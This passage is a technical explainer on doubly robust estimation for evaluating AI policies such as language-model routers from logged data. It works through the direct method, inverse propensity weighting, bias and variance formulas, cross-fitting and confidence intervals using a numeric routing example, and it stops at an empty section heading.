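# Doubly robust estimation for evaluating AI policies when the models behind the evaluation are wrong

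## The evaluation problem and its two simple estimators

Doubly robust estimation is a method for estimating an average when some of the outcomes are missing. An analyst fits one model to predict outcomes and another to predict the chance that an outcome appears in the data, then combines them. Given enough data, the estimate is accurate if either model is correct. The method grew out of survey sampling and the analysis of incomplete data. Researchers now apply it to AI systems, usually to estimate how well a system would perform on average if it were deployed.

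A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action for each context. A web portal's rule for choosing which story to show a visitor is a policy. A language model is also a policy. *OTROPE* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate language models from existing data, treats the user's prompt as the context and the generated response as the action. The *policy value* is the average outcome that would result from using the policy. The outcome is a number, which can represent a click, a solved task or a human rating.

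The obvious way to learn a policy's value is to run it. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, found this slow and expensive for the search engine Bing's advertising system, where each trial required a complete implementation of the change and typically a couple of months of traffic. Evaluators therefore use data that another policy, the *logging policy*, has already produced. The policy they want to evaluate is the *target policy*.

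### Why outcomes are missing

A log records only the outcome of the action that was taken. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that records whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it displayed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. If the target policy would have displayed a different advertisement, the log lacks the outcome needed to estimate the policy's value. *Causal Inference* (Ding and Li, 2017) explains more generally that each case has one potential outcome for every possible action and the data contain at most one of them, so any question about the effect of an action is a question about missing data.

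Labels go missing in the same way. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), every logged response has a cheap score from a *judge*, a language model that scores outputs in place of a human, but the trusted outcome is observed only where a label indicator equals 1. The evaluator knows the action and the response, and lacks only the label. The missing labels need not be random either. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotators may be less likely to rate difficult or long examples.

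Running the target policy on the old contexts fills the gaps for an image classifier because, as Bottou and colleagues explain, the correct label of a photograph is the same whichever classifier is used. For a language model, it fills them only partly. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, distinguish generating an outcome from scoring it. An evaluator can often generate what another model would have written for a stored prompt, but the user who would have rated that text is no longer there to do so.

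### An example with easy and hard requests

Suppose a service has two language models, A and B, and a router that sends each request to one of them. Half of the requests are easy and half are hard. The current router is the logging policy, and it sends an easy request to B with probability 0.2 and a hard one with probability 0.8. B succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. The operator is thinking of dropping A, so the target policy always uses B, and its true value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

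In a log of 1,000 requests that matched these probabilities exactly, the counts would be as follows.

| | Requests | Sent to B | B's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 100 | 90 |
| Hard | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 290 |

The raw average over the logged B cases is 290/500, or 0.58. The log is accurate, but B got four hard requests for every easy one, whereas under the target policy it would get equal numbers of each. Frauen and colleagues describe the same problem in real routing systems, where the larger model can look worse than it is because the router sent it the harder queries.

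An estimator is a recipe that turns data into an estimate. Its *bias* is the average of its estimates over many logs of the same kind, minus the truth. Its *variance* measures how widely those estimates scatter around their average. An estimator is *consistent* if its estimates approach the truth as the log grows. The raw average has a bias of about −0.12 and is not consistent, since even with a log of a million requests, its estimates would only cluster more tightly around 0.58.

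### Two conditions the data must meet

No amount of modelling repairs the raw average unless the log holds enough information to repair it with. Two conditions usually secure this.

The first is *overlap*, also called support or positivity, which means that the logging policy sometimes took each action the target policy might take in the same context. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) formally requires the logging policy to have positive probability wherever the target policy does. Overlap would fail if the operator had sent every easy request to A to save money, because the log would then contain no easy requests handled by B. A weighted average of the observed successes, of the kind described below, would come to 0.25 instead of 0.70, because the easy requests would contribute nothing. The shortfall of 0.45 is B's expected reward on those requests, 0.5 × 0.9, which matches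 the result in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) that the bias equals the expected reward on the unsupported actions. An outcome model would still produce an estimate, but it would have to extrapolate B's performance on easy requests from hard ones.

Overlap is much harder to achieve in practice with free text than with a choice between two models. The set of possible responses is unbounded, and according to *The Replay Gap* (2026), the model that produced the log gives almost no probability to most of what another model would write. The formal condition may still hold, since a response with a probability of one in a trillion is possible, but no log of realistic size will contain that particular response.

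The second condition is *no hidden confounding*, which means that the recorded context includes everything that affected both the choice of action and the outcome. Under this condition, the choice of action is as good as random among cases with the same recorded context. Ding and Li call this ignorability and describe it as an assumption that the data cannot directly validate.

Jin and Syrgkanis describe how it fails when users choose their own model. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for concise summaries and then rate its summaries generously. The model's ratings then come from people already disposed to like it, which can't be detected from the log if their preference isn't recorded. In coding, the difficulty of a repository may affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the assistant's patch works.

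Suppose the log of easy and hard requests had never recorded difficulty. It would show only that B handled half of the requests and succeeded on 0.58 of those. Both numbers would describe the recorded data accurately, and an evaluator who fitted flawless models to the log would still arrive at 0.58. Neither a better model nor a longer log would correct the error, because it would come from the missing record of difficulty.

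Assigning models at random, instead of letting users choose, prevents taste and difficulty from influencing the assignment, even if nobody recorded them. A router's own logs can be nearly as good if the software chose using only recorded inputs and a random number. When a person made the choice, the evaluator has to argue that the recorded data account for these influences, and Frauen and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough for routing data.

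Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, assume both conditions. They also assume that the model assigned to one request does not affect the outcome of another, an assumption that rarely causes trouble in this setting. Their experiment shows how easily the second condition fails. They took a benchmark in which 13 language models had answered every prompt and kept one answer per prompt, picking each model with a probability that rose with its actual accuracy on that prompt. They then trained routers on an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt's text. Anything that affected a model's accuracy but was missing from the embedding therefore influenced selection without appearing in the context. Adjusting for selection still helped considerably. When cost was ignored, a router trained without adjustment scored 66.9 out of 100, one built on a separate outcome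 model for each language model scored 83.3, and one trained on all the answers scored 86.0. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated logs with one pattern of selection.

### The direct method

Given the two conditions, an evaluator can fill in the missing outcomes. An *outcome model* predicts the outcome from the context and the action. The *direct method* applies it to every context in the log, with the action that the target policy would take, and averages the predictions:

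$$\hat V_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat m(x_i,a)$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, $x_i$ is the context of case $i$, $\pi(a\mid x_i)$ is the target policy's probability of action $a$ in that context, and $\hat m(x_i,a)$ is the predicted outcome. The target policy in the example always uses B, so the inner sum reduces to the prediction for B.

A correct outcome model predicts 0.9 for B on an easy request and 0.5 on a hard one. The evaluator applies these predictions to all 1,000 requests, including the 500 that went to A, and gets (500 × 0.9 + 500 × 0.5)/1,000 = 0.70. Averaging over all requests is important because it weights the predictions, which are based on outcomes from the B cases, by the mix of easy and hard requests in the whole log.

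Now suppose that difficulty is in the log but the evaluator's model ignores it. The model, fitted to the 500 B cases, predicts 0.58 for every request, so the direct method returns 0.58. The model is *misspecified*, meaning that more data cannot correct it, because its one adjustable number cannot be both 0.9 for easy requests and 0.5 for hard ones. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias of the direct method is the outcome model's error averaged over the contexts and actions of the target policy. Here the errors are −0.32 on easy requests and +0.08 on hard ones, which average to a bias of −0.12.

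The two errors differ in size because the model was fitted mostly to hard requests, which made up 400 of its 500 cases. Its predictions are therefore nearly right for hard requests and far off for the others. Dudík and colleagues see this as a general weakness of the direct method. An analyst typically fits the outcome model without considering the target policy, so the model fits best where the logging policy supplied the most data, which may not be where evaluating the target policy requires accuracy.

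Bottou and colleagues discuss a medical case with the same structure and real numbers. Doctors treated 350 kidney-stone patients with open surgery and 350 with a less invasive procedure. The success rates were 78 per cent and 83 per cent, which seems to favour the less invasive procedure, but doctors had given it mostly to patients with small stones, who do better under either treatment. Open surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93 per cent against 87) and large ones (73 against 69). The direct method, with stone size as the context, averages each treatment's two rates over all 700 patients, which reverses the ranking to about 83 per cent for open surgery and 78 for the other procedure. Bottou and colleagues add that nobody can fully trust these corrected figures without being certain that stone size was the only factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and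 the outcome.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The second estimator makes no attempt to predict outcomes. It uses the observed ones and corrects the mix. The *propensity* is the probability, given the context, that the logging policy took the action in question, or, where labels are missing, that somebody supplied a label. *Inverse propensity weighting* (IPW) divides each observed outcome by its propensity. More generally, it multiplies the outcome by an *importance weight*, the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's:

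$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,y_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the logged action, $y_i$ is its outcome, and $\hat\pi_0$ is the evaluator's estimate of the logging policy's probabilities. Requests that went to A get weight zero because the target policy never uses A.

With the correct propensities, an easy request that went to B has weight 1/0.2 = 5, because it represents itself and four easy requests that went to A. A hard request that went to B has weight 1/0.8 = 1.25. The 90 easy successes count as 450 and the 200 hard ones as 250, so the estimate is 700/1,000 = 0.70. If the evaluator ignores difficulty when estimating the propensities, they get 0.5 for every request, because B handled half of them. Each request that went to B then has weight 2, the 290 successes count as 580, and the estimate is 0.58 again.

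So each method rests on a single model. An evaluator who uses the direct method stakes everything on the outcome model and needs to know nothing about how the router behaved. With IPW everything depends on the propensities, and no theory of why B succeeds or fails is necessary. Which is the safer bet varies with the setting. Survey statisticians, who first used this kind of weighting, choose the sampling probabilities themselves and so know them exactly. An operator who records the router's probabilities with each decision is in the same position. Someone studying which outputs volunteers chose to rate has to estimate the propensities, and may be no better at that than at predicting the ratings. (A combined estimator, which needs only one of the two models to be right, is the subject of the next section.)

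Even with exact propensities, IPW has a cost in noise. Dudík and colleagues break its variance into parts. For a target policy that always picks B, and with correct propensities, their formula becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{IPW}})=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}[m(x)]+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-\pi_0(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\,m(x)^2\right]\right)$$

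where $m(x)$ is B's true success rate in context $x$, $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of its outcomes there, and $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the router chose B. The first part comes from the chance mix of easy and hard requests, the second from B's luck on individual requests, and the third from the lottery over which requests reached B at all. In the example the parts are 0.04, 0.38 and 1.65, for a total of 2.07. With 1,000 requests the standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth, is about 0.046. Running B on all 1,000 requests would give about 0.014.

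Almost all of the third part comes from the easy requests, where the propensity is low. If the router had sent only 2 per cent of them to B, the log would contain about ten such cases, each with a weight of 50. One more or one fewer success among those ten would move the estimate by 0.05. The estimator would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be about 0.15, too large to tell a good model from a mediocre one. Bottou and colleagues warn that with very small probabilities the variance can even be infinite, and the usual confidence intervals then have no justification.

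Errors in estimating propensities matter more when the propensities are small. An evaluator who estimates 0.01 when the truth is 0.02 is off by one percentage point but doubles the weight. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, measured the effect in a simulated population with a true mean of 210, in which half of the outcomes were missing and the observed half averaged 200. They estimated the mean from 1,000 random samples, once with correct models and once with plausible wrong ones whose fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models. In samples of 1,000 units, the root mean squared error of the direct method, a linear regression, rose from 1.17 with the correct model to 1.72 with the wrong one. For IPW, in a version that divides by the sum of the weights for stability, it rose from 1.81 to 12.10. With the wrong model, the IPW error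 was larger in samples of 1,000 than in samples of 200, where it was 8.35, which Kang and Schafer attribute partly to a few enormous weights. The outcome in their population was easy to predict, which favours regression, and they note that a good analyst would not accept such weights without revising the propensity model. If the covariates were poor predictors of the outcome, the regression estimate would move back towards the biased average of the observed cases.

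## Building a doubly robust estimator

A doubly robust estimator starts with the direct method's estimate and uses the logged outcomes to correct it. The outcome model predicts an outcome for every case. Where the log also holds the real outcome, the evaluator subtracts the prediction from it to get the error. A weighted average of these errors estimates the average error across the whole log, including the cases without an outcome, and the evaluator adds this weighted average to the direct method's estimate.

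### The formula

The simplest setting is an average with missing outcomes, such as the average rating of a set of responses when humans have rated only some of them. Let $r_i$ equal 1 if the outcome of case $i$ is in the data and 0 if it is missing. Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2026), in *Rescuing double robustness*, give the estimator as

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(x_i)+\frac{r_i}{\hat\pi_0(x_i)}\bigl(y_i-\hat m(x_i)\bigr)\right]$$

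where $\hat m(x_i)$ is the predicted outcome and $\hat\pi_0(x_i)$ the estimated propensity. A case without an outcome contributes only its prediction, because $r_i=0$ removes the second part. A case with an outcome contributes its prediction plus its error divided by its propensity, so that, as in IPW, it also stands in for similar cases without one. The average of the second part over all $n$ cases is the *correction term*.

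For a policy value, the version that Dudík and colleagues use is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat m(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\bigl(y_i-\hat m(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The first part is the direct method, and the second is a correction that multiplies each prediction error by the importance weight. The formula reduces to IPW when the outcome model always predicts zero, and to the direct method when the propensities are infinite, because the correction is then zero.

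Kennedy (2022) points out in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning* that averaging an outcome that is sometimes missing is mathematically the same problem as finding the average outcome if everyone received one particular action. So for a target policy that always uses model B, the second formula reduces to the first, with $r_i=1$ for the requests that went to B. The first formula is enough for the router example and the derivations below.

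The outcome model that ignores difficulty predicts 0.58 for every request. We can pair it with the correct propensities, which are 0.2 for easy requests and 0.8 for hard ones. We then calculate the correction term from the 500 requests that went to B.

| | Sent to B | Successes | Predicted successes | Error | Weight | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 90 | 58 | +32 | 5 | +160 |
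| Hard | 400 | 200 | 232 | −32 | 1.25 | −40 |

Dividing the weighted errors by 1,000 gives +0.16 and −0.04, so the estimate is 0.58 + 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.70, which is the true value. Without weights the two errors would cancel, which is why the outcome model looks unbiased on the data used to fit it.

In the reverse case, the outcome model correctly predicts 0.9 for easy requests and 0.5 for hard ones, but the evaluator wrongly uses a propensity of 0.5 for every request. The direct method gives 0.70. B succeeded on 90 easy requests and 200 hard ones, as predicted, so the errors sum to zero in each group. Multiplying those sums by the wrong weight still gives a correction of zero, and the estimate stays at 0.70.

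### Why one correct model is enough

The arithmetic works because of a general property of the formula. Treat the two fitted models as fixed, as they would be if the evaluator had fitted them to other data, and consider all cases with the same context $x$. The average contribution of such a case is

$$\begin{aligned}
&\hat m(x)+\frac{\Pr(r=1\mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(x)}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\,r=1]-\hat m(x)\Bigr)\\
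&\quad=\hat m(x)+\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\hat\pi_0(x)}\Bigl(m(x)-\hat m(x)\Bigr)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because a case contributes an error only if its outcome is in the data. In the second line, $\pi_0(x)$ is the true propensity, and $m(x)$, the average outcome of all cases with that context, replaces the average *observed* outcome. This replacement requires that there be no hidden confounding. Without that condition, the derivation stops at the first line and neither protection follows.

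If the outcome model is correct, $\hat m(x)=m(x)$ and the last bracket is zero:

$$m(x)+\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\hat\pi_0(x)}\times 0=m(x)$$

The propensities can be anything. If instead the propensities are correct, the fraction equals 1:

$$\hat m(x)+1\times\bigl(m(x)-\hat m(x)\bigr)=m(x)$$

The prediction cancels, however bad it was. In both cases the average contribution is $m(x)$, and averaging $m(x)$ over contexts gives the policy value.

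Testa and colleagues explain the cancellation by rewriting the formula as the direct method's estimate, plus the IPW estimate, minus the weighted average of the predictions for the observed cases. With the constant prediction and correct propensities, this gives 0.58 + 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.70. With the correct outcome model and wrong propensities, it gives 0.70 + 0.58 − 0.58 = 0.70. In both cases the third quantity cancels the wrong estimate, so the evaluator doesn't have to know which estimate is right.

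### The bias when neither model is exact

The same derivation gives the bias for any pair of models. Subtracting the truth, $m(x)$, from the average contribution leaves

$$\hat m(x)-m(x)+\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\hat\pi_0(x)}\bigl(m(x)-\hat m(x)\bigr)$$

and collecting terms and averaging over contexts gives

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(\hat m(x)-m(x)\bigr)\left(1-\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\hat\pi_0(x)}\right)\right]$$

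The first factor is the outcome model's error, the predicted outcome minus the true one. The second is the relative weighting error, one minus the ratio of the true propensity to the estimated one. The average of their product is the *product bias*. For a policy that randomizes its actions, Dudík and colleagues prove the same identity with the average also taken over the target policy's actions. The identity is exact at any sample size as long as the models are fixed.

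Both factors can be small but nonzero. Suppose the outcome model predicts 0.85 for easy requests and 0.45 for hard ones, each 0.05 too low, and the evaluator estimates the propensities as 0.25 and 0.75 when the true values are 0.2 and 0.8. The direct method then has a bias of −0.05, and IPW has a bias of about −0.073. In the doubly robust estimator, the easy requests contribute −0.05 × 0.2 = −0.01 and the hard ones contribute −0.05 × (−0.067) = +0.003, which average to a bias of about −0.003.

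Dudík and colleagues note that the bias disappears if, for every context and action that matters, at least one of the two models is correct. For example, an evaluator could predict B's success perfectly on easy requests and badly on hard ones, with correct propensities only for the hard ones, and the estimate would still be unbiased.

If the evaluator ignores difficulty in both models, the doubly robust estimator is no longer protected from bias. The easy requests contribute −0.32 × 0.6 and the hard ones 0.08 × (−0.6), and the average is −0.12, the same bias as that of each simple estimator. With other pairs of wrong models, the doubly robust estimator can do worse than either simple one. If the estimated propensity is too high, the second factor is between 0 and 1, so the correction still removes part of the outcome model's error in that context. If the estimate is less than half the true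 propensity, the second factor is below −1, and the correction overshoots so far that the remaining error is larger than the original.

### Precision and the efficiency bound

Double robustness concerns bias, but the outcome model also reduces noise, and an evaluator who knows the propensities exactly may want it for that reason alone. For a target policy that always picks B, the variance formula of Dudík and colleagues becomes, with correct propensities,

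$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{DR}})=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}[m(x)]+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-\pi_0(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\bigl(\hat m(x)-m(x)\bigr)^2\right]\right)$$

This formula differs from the one for IPW only in the last part, which comes from the lottery over which requests reached B. There, the squared error of the prediction replaces the squared success rate. The lottery matters less because the correction term only has to make up for the prediction's error.

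| Estimator, with correct propensities | Last part | Total | Standard error, 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPW | 1.65 | 2.07 | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, constant prediction of 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, correct outcome model | 0 | 0.42 | 0.021 |

Even the outcome model that ignores difficulty nearly halves the standard error. To get the same precision from IPW, the operator would need a log more than three times as long. An outcome model worse than predicting zero everywhere would increase the standard error instead.

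The last row of the table is also the best guarantee that any estimator can have. A problem is *semiparametric* when the target is one number, or a few, and the rest of the distribution may have almost any shape. Estimating B's average success rate without assuming how success depends on the request is such a problem. The *efficiency bound* is the smallest variance that an estimator can guarantee in large samples for every distribution close to the true one.

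Kennedy derives the bound from an older result, the Cramér–Rao bound, which applies to families of distributions that differ in a single number. If such a family includes the true distribution, its bound also holds when almost any distribution is possible, because allowing more distributions can't make estimation easier. The efficiency bound is the largest bound from any such family. For the policy that always uses B, it equals the first two parts of the variance formula, or 0.42 divided by $n$ in the example.

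An efficient estimator makes the fullest use of the data under weak assumptions, but an analyst who can defend stronger assumptions may do better. For instance, an analyst who knew that outcomes followed a straight line could use that knowledge to gain precision. Kang and Schafer also stress that the efficiency guarantee holds only when both models are correct. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, a short discussion paper, show that all doubly robust estimators then have the same large-sample variance, regardless of how the analyst fitted the two models. The way the analyst builds the estimator matters when a model is wrong or the sample is small.

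### From survey sampling to machine learning

Statisticians arrived at the formula in two ways. Kang and Schafer trace one to Claes Cassel, Carl-Erik Särndal and Jan Wretman, who proposed it for surveys in 1976. They used a regression to predict the outcome for everyone in the population, then used the weighted prediction errors of the people sampled to remove the bias. The sampling probabilities were known, so only the regression could be wrong, and the correction protected against that. In 1983 they extended the approach to surveys in which some people don't respond, where the analyst has to estimate each person's probability of responding.

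James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao came from the other side in 1994, in work on regression with incomplete data. They began with inverse propensity weighting and added a term that averages zero when the propensities are correct. For a simple mean, each case then contributes

$$\frac{r_i}{\hat\pi_0(x_i)}\,y_i+\left(1-\frac{r_i}{\hat\pi_0(x_i)}\right)\hat m(x_i)$$

which is the earlier formula with its terms in a different order. This origin explains the name *augmented IPW*, which is still common. Robins and his colleagues wanted the extra term for precision. The protection against a wrong propensity model came to prominence later, and Kang and Schafer credit Daniel Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins (1999) with the result that the estimator stays consistent if either model is right. Heejung Bang and Robins recommended it for routine use in 2005, on the grounds that it gives an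 analyst "two chances to get nearly correct inferences", a recommendation that Kang and Schafer disputed with simulations in which both models were slightly wrong.

The models in this literature were mostly small regressions with a few coefficients. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016, published in a journal in 2018) worked out how to use random forests, neural networks and similar methods instead. The approach, now usually called double machine learning, combines a formula that is insensitive to small errors in the nuisance models with a way of splitting the data. Jerzy Neyman had introduced the first idea in 1959, and theorists had used sample splitting since the 1970s. Nobody expects a random forest to be exactly right on a finite log, so the question becomes how quickly its errors shrink as the log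 grows.

### Two slowly learned models

The natural benchmark for the models' errors is sampling error, which would remain even if the models were perfect. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as much data halves it. The error of a correct regression with a few coefficients shrinks at the same rate, but the error of flexible methods shrinks more slowly. These methods have to learn the shape of the relationship as well as its size, and they avoid fitting noise by using *regularisation*, which favours simpler answers but introduces some bias.

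With the direct method, this bias carries over fully into the estimate. Suppose the outcome model's error shrinks like $n^{-0.3}$. Ignoring constants, that error is about 0.063 with 10,000 cases, when the sampling error is 0.01. With a million cases, it is 0.016 and the sampling error is 0.001. The bias falls more slowly than the sampling error, so it goes from about six times the sampling error to about sixteen times. A confidence interval based only on sampling error would therefore become less trustworthy as the log grew.

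The bias of the doubly robust estimator is a product of the two models' errors. If both errors shrink like $n^{-0.3}$, the product shrinks like $n^{-0.6}$. It is about 0.004 with 10,000 cases and 0.00025 with a million. That is 40 per cent and then 25 per cent of the sampling error, and it eventually becomes negligible. In general, the product must shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which is usually stated as a requirement that each model's error shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Kennedy notes that the rates need not be equal, so a quickly learned propensity model can make up for a slowly learned outcome model.

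This protection differs from the older one, which allows one model to stay wrong however much data there is, as long as the other is right. If the outcome model is misspecified, its error settles at some fixed size, and the product of the two errors shrinks no faster than the propensity error. The estimate still approaches the truth, but if a flexible method learns the propensities at a rate of $n^{-0.3}$, the estimate converges at that rate too, and the ordinary confidence interval is too narrow and centered in the wrong place. Kennedy separately treats the case where the analyst uses a simple parametric model for each part. The leftover error then behaves like another sample average, so the estimate remains approximately normal, but the standard error has to account for this extra term.

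| Outcome model | Propensities | Does the estimate approach the truth? | Is the ordinary interval valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ | Error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Known exactly | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Correct small regression | Yes | Only with an adjusted standard error |
| Wrong | Learned slowly by a flexible method | Yes, slowly | Generally not |
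| Wrong | Wrong | Generally not | No |

In the second row, the operator recorded the router's probabilities, so the weighting error is zero. The product is therefore also zero, and the outcome model affects only the estimate's precision.

It is hard to establish whether a real model meets the $n^{-1/4}$ condition. Kennedy gives a benchmark for smooth functions. If the true function has $d$ inputs and $s$ well-behaved derivatives, the best possible error shrinks like $n^{-1/(2+d/s)}$, which is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only if $s$ is more than half of $d$. With 50 inputs and 5 derivatives, the rate is $n^{-1/12}$, and halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data. Methods can do much better if the problem has a simple structure, for example if only a few inputs matter.

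In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that many of the proofs behind this theory do not cover standard software with its default settings, and that no known method reaches the rate if the function is high-dimensional and has no simplifying structure. An embedding of a prompt can easily contain hundreds of numbers, so an evaluator who relies on one is assuming that a much simpler pattern in it drives the outcomes. That may well be reasonable, but the convergence theorem can't support this assumption because it starts from it.

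### Cross-fitting and the confidence interval

The derivations above treated the models as fixed. Fitting them to the same cases used to compute the correction term breaks this assumption and can introduce a new bias. In the extreme case, the outcome model is flexible enough to reproduce every outcome in its training data. Its errors on those cases are all zero, so the correction term is zero and the doubly robust estimate equals the direct method's estimate.

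Much milder overfitting can also bias the estimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed an outcome model that equals the truth plus a tiny share of each training case's noise. That share shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, so the model is excellent by any ordinary measure. Yet the bias it causes grows without limit relative to the sampling error, because the noise in the model is correlated with the noise in the cases used for the estimate. When they fitted the model on one half of the data and computed the estimate on the other, the bias vanished.

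Using each half of the data for only one task would waste information. *Cross-fitting* avoids this by swapping the halves and averaging the two results, and it works with any number of parts. The following procedure adapts the general algorithm of Ahrens and colleagues to a policy value.

1. Divide the cases at random into $K$ parts of about equal size, usually five to ten. Put related cases, such as all requests from one user, in the same part.
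2. Set one part aside and fit the outcome model and the propensity model on all the others. If the log contains the true propensities, use those.
3. Apply the fitted models to the part set aside. For each case in it, compute the contribution

$$\hat\psi_i=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat m(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\bigl(y_i-\hat m(x_i,a_i)\bigr)$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every part has had its turn.
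5. Average the $n$ contributions. The result is the estimate $\hat V$.
6. Compute the standard error from the spread of the contributions:

$$\widehat{\text{SE}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat\psi_i-\hat V\bigr)^2}$$

7. Report $\hat V\pm1.96\,\widehat{\text{SE}}$ as the 95 per cent confidence interval. If several cases come from one user, first add up the deviations $\hat\psi_i-\hat V$ for each user and then square the sums.

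The standard error formula does not account for errors in estimating the nuisance models. This is valid because, under the theorem's conditions, those errors have a negligible effect on the estimate. The contributions below are from the router example, with both models correct.

| Request | Number | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, sent to A | 400 | 0.9 |
| Easy, B succeeded | 90 | 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4 |
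| Easy, B failed | 10 | 0.9 − 5 × 0.9 = −3.6 |
| Hard, sent to A | 100 | 0.5 |
| Hard, B succeeded | 200 | 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.5 = 1.125 |
| Hard, B failed | 200 | 0.5 − 1.25 × 0.5 = −0.125 |

They average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.65, so the standard error is 0.021 and the interval runs from 0.66 to 0.74. The ten easy requests on which B failed account for 44 per cent of the variance. They were rare and surprising, and each carried a weight of 5.

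Over many logs, a valid 95 per cent interval contains the true value 95 per cent of the time. For this one to be valid, the log must have overlap and no hidden confounding, and the propensities must not be close to zero. The cases, or the users they come from, must be independent. The product of the two models' errors must be small compared with the standard error. Cross-fitting addresses overfitting, but it does not correct a wrong model or a missing variable.

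Before cross-fitting became popular, theorists avoided overfitting by assuming that the models were not too complex. Kennedy considers this more restrictive than cross-fitting because the assumption may exclude common methods such as random forests. An analyst who uses a plain regression with few coefficients can still rely on the assumption and skip cross-fitting.

Ahrens and colleagues tested the combination in a simulation based on real data about 9,915 American households. The task was to estimate how much eligibility for a workplace pension plan adds to a household's financial assets. The true effect in the simulated data was about $6,889, and they estimated it 10,000 times with random forests as the nuisance models.

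| Estimator | Cross-fitted? | Bias ($) | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | Yes | 47 | 94.5% |
| Doubly robust | No | 142 | 91.1% |
| Direct method | Yes | 595 | 83.4% |
| IPW | Yes | 756 | 85.1% |

The doubly robust formula made a larger difference here than cross-fitting. Cross-fitting the direct method or IPW barely changed their bias. Their intervals also had an advantage no analyst would have, because they used the standard deviation from the simulation itself. Without cross-fitting, the doubly robust intervals had too little coverage, mainly because the estimated standard errors were too small. When Ahrens and colleagues used the simulation's standard deviation for those intervals too, coverage rose to 94.5 per cent. The simulation used a single design with ample data, so we can't infer from it how the method performs on a log with severe selection.

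Cross-fitting also adds some randomness, because the estimate changes slightly with how the data are divided. In a study of hospital admissions and medical spending, with 176 people in one group and 228 in the other, Ahrens and colleagues obtained estimates between $3,204 and $3,486 from five different divisions of the data, a range of about 30 per cent of the standard error. They advise repeating the procedure several times and reporting the median estimate. To calculate its standard error, they add each run's squared standard error to the squared distance between its estimate and the median, then take the square root of the median of these sums. Large differences between runs suggest that the models are unstable or that overlap is poor.

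All of this relies on large-sample approximations, and it is hard to know when a sample is large enough. Dudík and colleagues prove a bound that holds at every sample size for outcomes between 0 and 1. To use it, an evaluator needs limits on the size of the weights and on the errors of both models, which are seldom known. Dudík and colleagues also expect the bound to be too loose for most uses. It includes the product of the two models' errors as a term that remains however long the log is, whereas the ordinary interval assumes this term is negligible.

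### Targeted maximum likelihood

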